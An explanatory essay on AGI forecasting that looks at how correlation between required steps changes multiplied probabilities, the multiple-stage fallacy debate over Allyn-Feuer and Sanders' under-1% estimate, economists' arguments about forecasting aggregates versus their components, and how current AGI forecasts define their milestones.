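Some sceptics list the breakthroughs that AGI still needs. One such list names six problems: planning tasks that contain smaller tasks, learning continually, learning from video, learning from few examples, coping with the unfamiliar, and being reliable. Its author thinks AGI is very unlikely within five to ten years but doesn't multiply any probabilities.

Suppose a forecast counts six unsolved problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved by some date. If the six are independent, the chance that researchers solve them all by then is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If they are so closely related that solving one solves the rest, the chance is 50%.

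The truth is probably somewhere in between. For example, AI research might be equally likely to turn out easy or hard. If it is easy, researchers have a 90% chance of solving each problem, and if it is hard, they have a 10% chance. Each problem still has a 50% chance of being solved overall, but the chance of solving all six is now 27%.

Sometimes an advance in AI requires only one of several methods to work. If any of six new methods would be enough, and each has an independent 20% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁶, or 74%. If they all succeed or fail together, the chance is only 20%. The middle row below again assumes that research is equally likely to be easy or hard, and gives each method a 36% chance of success if it is easy and a 4% chance if it is hard.

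| How the six are related | All six needed, 50% each | Any one enough, 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1.6% | 74% |
| Partly related | 27% | 57% |
| Succeed or fail together | 50% | 20% |

If advances tend to succeed or fail together, AI is more likely to get all of them and less likely to get at least one. A forecaster who treats them as independent will therefore be too pessimistic when AI needs all of them and too optimistic when it needs only one.

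The six problems on the sceptic's list seem to overlap. A system that could learn a new idea from one or two examples would probably also cope better with unfamiliar situations. If the six are really three independent problems, the chance of solving them all rises from 1.6% to 12.5%. There may also be more than one way to solve each problem. If each of the six had a second, independent route with a 50% chance of success, the chance of solving each would be 75%, and the chance of solving all six would be 18%.

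We can't always tell which kind of list we have. A robot might need to learn from video, or it might learn enough by practising in the real world. To decide, we have to know which abilities are complements and which are substitutes, and we can't work that out from the names of the problems.

### Ten steps to less than 1%

The best-known forecast of this kind, *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), breaks the arrival of AGI into ten steps and multiplies their probabilities to get 0.4%. It gives a 60% chance to suitable algorithms, 40% to training methods that are fast enough, and 16% to running costs low enough to compete with human workers. The product of these three is 3.8%. The other seven steps, which include cheap robots and avoiding a major war, reduce it about tenfold.

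The contest set a demanding definition of AGI, roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less. A system that could do everything a person can, but at ten times the price, wouldn't count.

The usual objection is that such estimates commit what Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, calls the multiple-stage fallacy. *The multiple stage fallacy* gives his main example. During the 2016 American election campaign, the statistician Nate Silver listed six things Donald Trump had to do to win the Republican nomination and gave each a 50% chance, which made Trump's overall chance 1.6%. Once Trump, who went on to win the nomination, had got through four of the six, Silver's numbers implied a 25% chance, but prediction markets put it at 74%.

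Yudkowsky argues that forecasters should multiply *conditional* probabilities. The estimate for the fifth stage should assume that Trump had already passed the first four, and a candidate who had done that was stronger than Silver had thought. People also hesitate to give any stage a chance above 90%, because it sounds overconfident. *Multiple stage fallacy* adds that a motivated sceptic "will be tempted to list more 'stages'".

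Multiplying conditional probabilities gives the right answer, though, if those probabilities are right. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say this is what they did. In the online discussion *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely*, one of them explains that they would have given several steps a much lower chance without assuming that the earlier ones had succeeded. For example, the time available for training depends on when suitable algorithms arrive. If they arrived only in 2038, developers would have just a few years to train AI for nearly every job.

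A critic in the same discussion made a different objection, that the paper requires too many things to go right separately. Suppose we add five random quantities, each as likely to be above its average as below. The total has an even chance of being above average, but requiring all five to be above average lowers the chance to 1 in 32. Similarly, much better algorithms could make up for expensive chips. The author replied that they don't make this mistake, and the critic conceded that the paper does discuss algorithms far more efficient than the brain.

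Conditional probabilities account for correlation between the steps, but if AGI could arrive without one of the ten, the product is still too low, however carefully someone estimated each number. The critic and the author disagree about such a case. The critic thinks developers could shorten training by running thousands of copies of a system at once, or could start by automating research, which would then help with physical work. The author answers that AI sometimes has to learn from the consequences of its actions in the real world, which is slow and expensive, as it has been for self-driving cars.

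The author also says that the small total comes from uncertainty about the individual steps, and that the critic is making the more confident claim. But this reasoning makes the answer depend on how finely the forecaster divides the problem. The ten probabilities have a geometric mean of about 58%. An equally uncertain forecaster who divided the problem into three steps and gave each 58% would get about 19%. With twenty steps, the answer would be about 0.002%. Uncertainty about whether AGI will arrive shouldn't become near certainty that it won't just because the forecaster lists more steps.

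A forecaster can check such an estimate by combining two neighbouring steps, directly estimating the chance that both happen, and comparing the result with the product of their separate estimates. If the direct estimate is usually higher, the separate estimates are too low or the steps overlap.

Long lists can also make an event seem too likely. *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the same mistake with alternatives instead of requirements. If six independent routes to AGI each have a 10% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is 47%. Someone who overestimates each at 20% gets 74%, and adding six more routes at 20% raises that to 93%. Both enthusiasts and sceptics can be tempted to lengthen their lists.

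### Predicting the total or its parts

A forecaster can extend a trend by studying the total or its components. Economists have argued about this choice for decades, mostly in work on investment, inflation and growth. Many assumed more detail was better. *On the questionable virtue of aggregation* (Zellner, 2009) quotes Robert Solow, who called this belief one of the profession's "deep-seated prejudices."

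Yehuda Grunfeld and Zvi Griliches argued in 1960 that economists rarely know enough about individual firms or households to model them well. The errors in many poor models can add up to more than the error in a single model of the total, so the simpler forecast may be better. *Should Aggregate Prior to Estimation Be the Rule?* (1969) replied that economists should often use the detailed data, including when the parts behave differently from one another.

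A total can be easier to predict than its parts because what is peculiar to each part matters less in the total. Suppose a shared cause accounts for 10% of the variation in each of 100 prices, and separate causes account for the other 90%. When the prices are added together, the effects of the separate causes largely cancel out while those of the shared cause add up, so the shared cause accounts for about 92% of the variation in the total. Someone studying one price at a time might ignore the shared cause because it explains so little of that price's variation.

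David Hendry and Kirstin Hubrich proposed a compromise in *Combining Disaggregate Forecasts or Combining Disaggregate Information to Forecast an Aggregate* (2011). They recommend predicting the total directly but including data on the parts in the model. For instance, an economist might use food and energy prices to predict overall inflation, instead of forecasting each price and adding up the results. This improved accuracy in their simulations, and they found support for it in American inflation data from before and after 1984.

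Adding information about the parts doesn't always improve a forecast of the whole. *Forecasting Aggregates by Disaggregates* (Hubrich and Hendry, 2005) explains that it should give the best forecast in theory, but forecasters have limited data and may choose the wrong model. Each extra component gives them more to estimate. They can reduce the problem by including only the components that help.

AI forecasters have very little data compared with economists. Ge and colleagues had only 15 leading systems for their two-component model, while an economist may have hundreds of months of prices. This lack of data favours a simple model of the total. Some of the gains from algorithms also depend on computing power, which favours modelling the total too, because separate forecasts for algorithms and computing power would leave out that connection.

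The best reason to look at the parts is knowing that one of them is about to change. If a forecaster knows that chip deliveries will fall next year, a model of overall capability that includes training compute, such as the formula from Ho and colleagues, can use that information, but a curve fitted only to past capability can't. An unexpected change doesn't favour either approach much. Hendry and Hubrich found that sudden shifts made forecasts less accurate but didn't alter which method was more accurate.

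### What current forecasts count

Most prominent AI forecasts count by function, meaning what a system can do. The forecasting site Metaculus asks when developers will announce the first general AI system, and defines it by tests that include answering questions and assembling a model car. The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled forecasters, defines general AI by how well it does people's jobs. Neither definition requires a language model, so a forecaster who thinks language models are a dead end could still give an early date if they expect a replacement soon.

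The Metaculus question on general AI requires a single unified system. If a company could do everything on the question's list with a collection of separate programs, it would have most of the practical benefits of general AI, but the question would not resolve. People who think AI is many technologies should therefore give a later date for this question than for one that allows any combination of programs.

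The AI Futures Timeline Model comes closer to treating AI as one system. It extends the trend in METR's time horizons to estimate when AI could replace an AI company's programmers, then models how automated research and computing power would affect further progress. The choice of unit matters more here than on Metaculus, where forecasters can privately allow for language models stalling and something else replacing them. A model fitted to the time horizons of language models assumes that the trend will continue through such a change, unless it includes a chance of a gap.

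Forecasts also predict different milestones, which can make them seem to disagree more than they do. If an expensive AI system passed all the tests in Metaculus' question in 2035, that question would be settled, but if the system still cost more than human workers in 2043, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders would also have been right.
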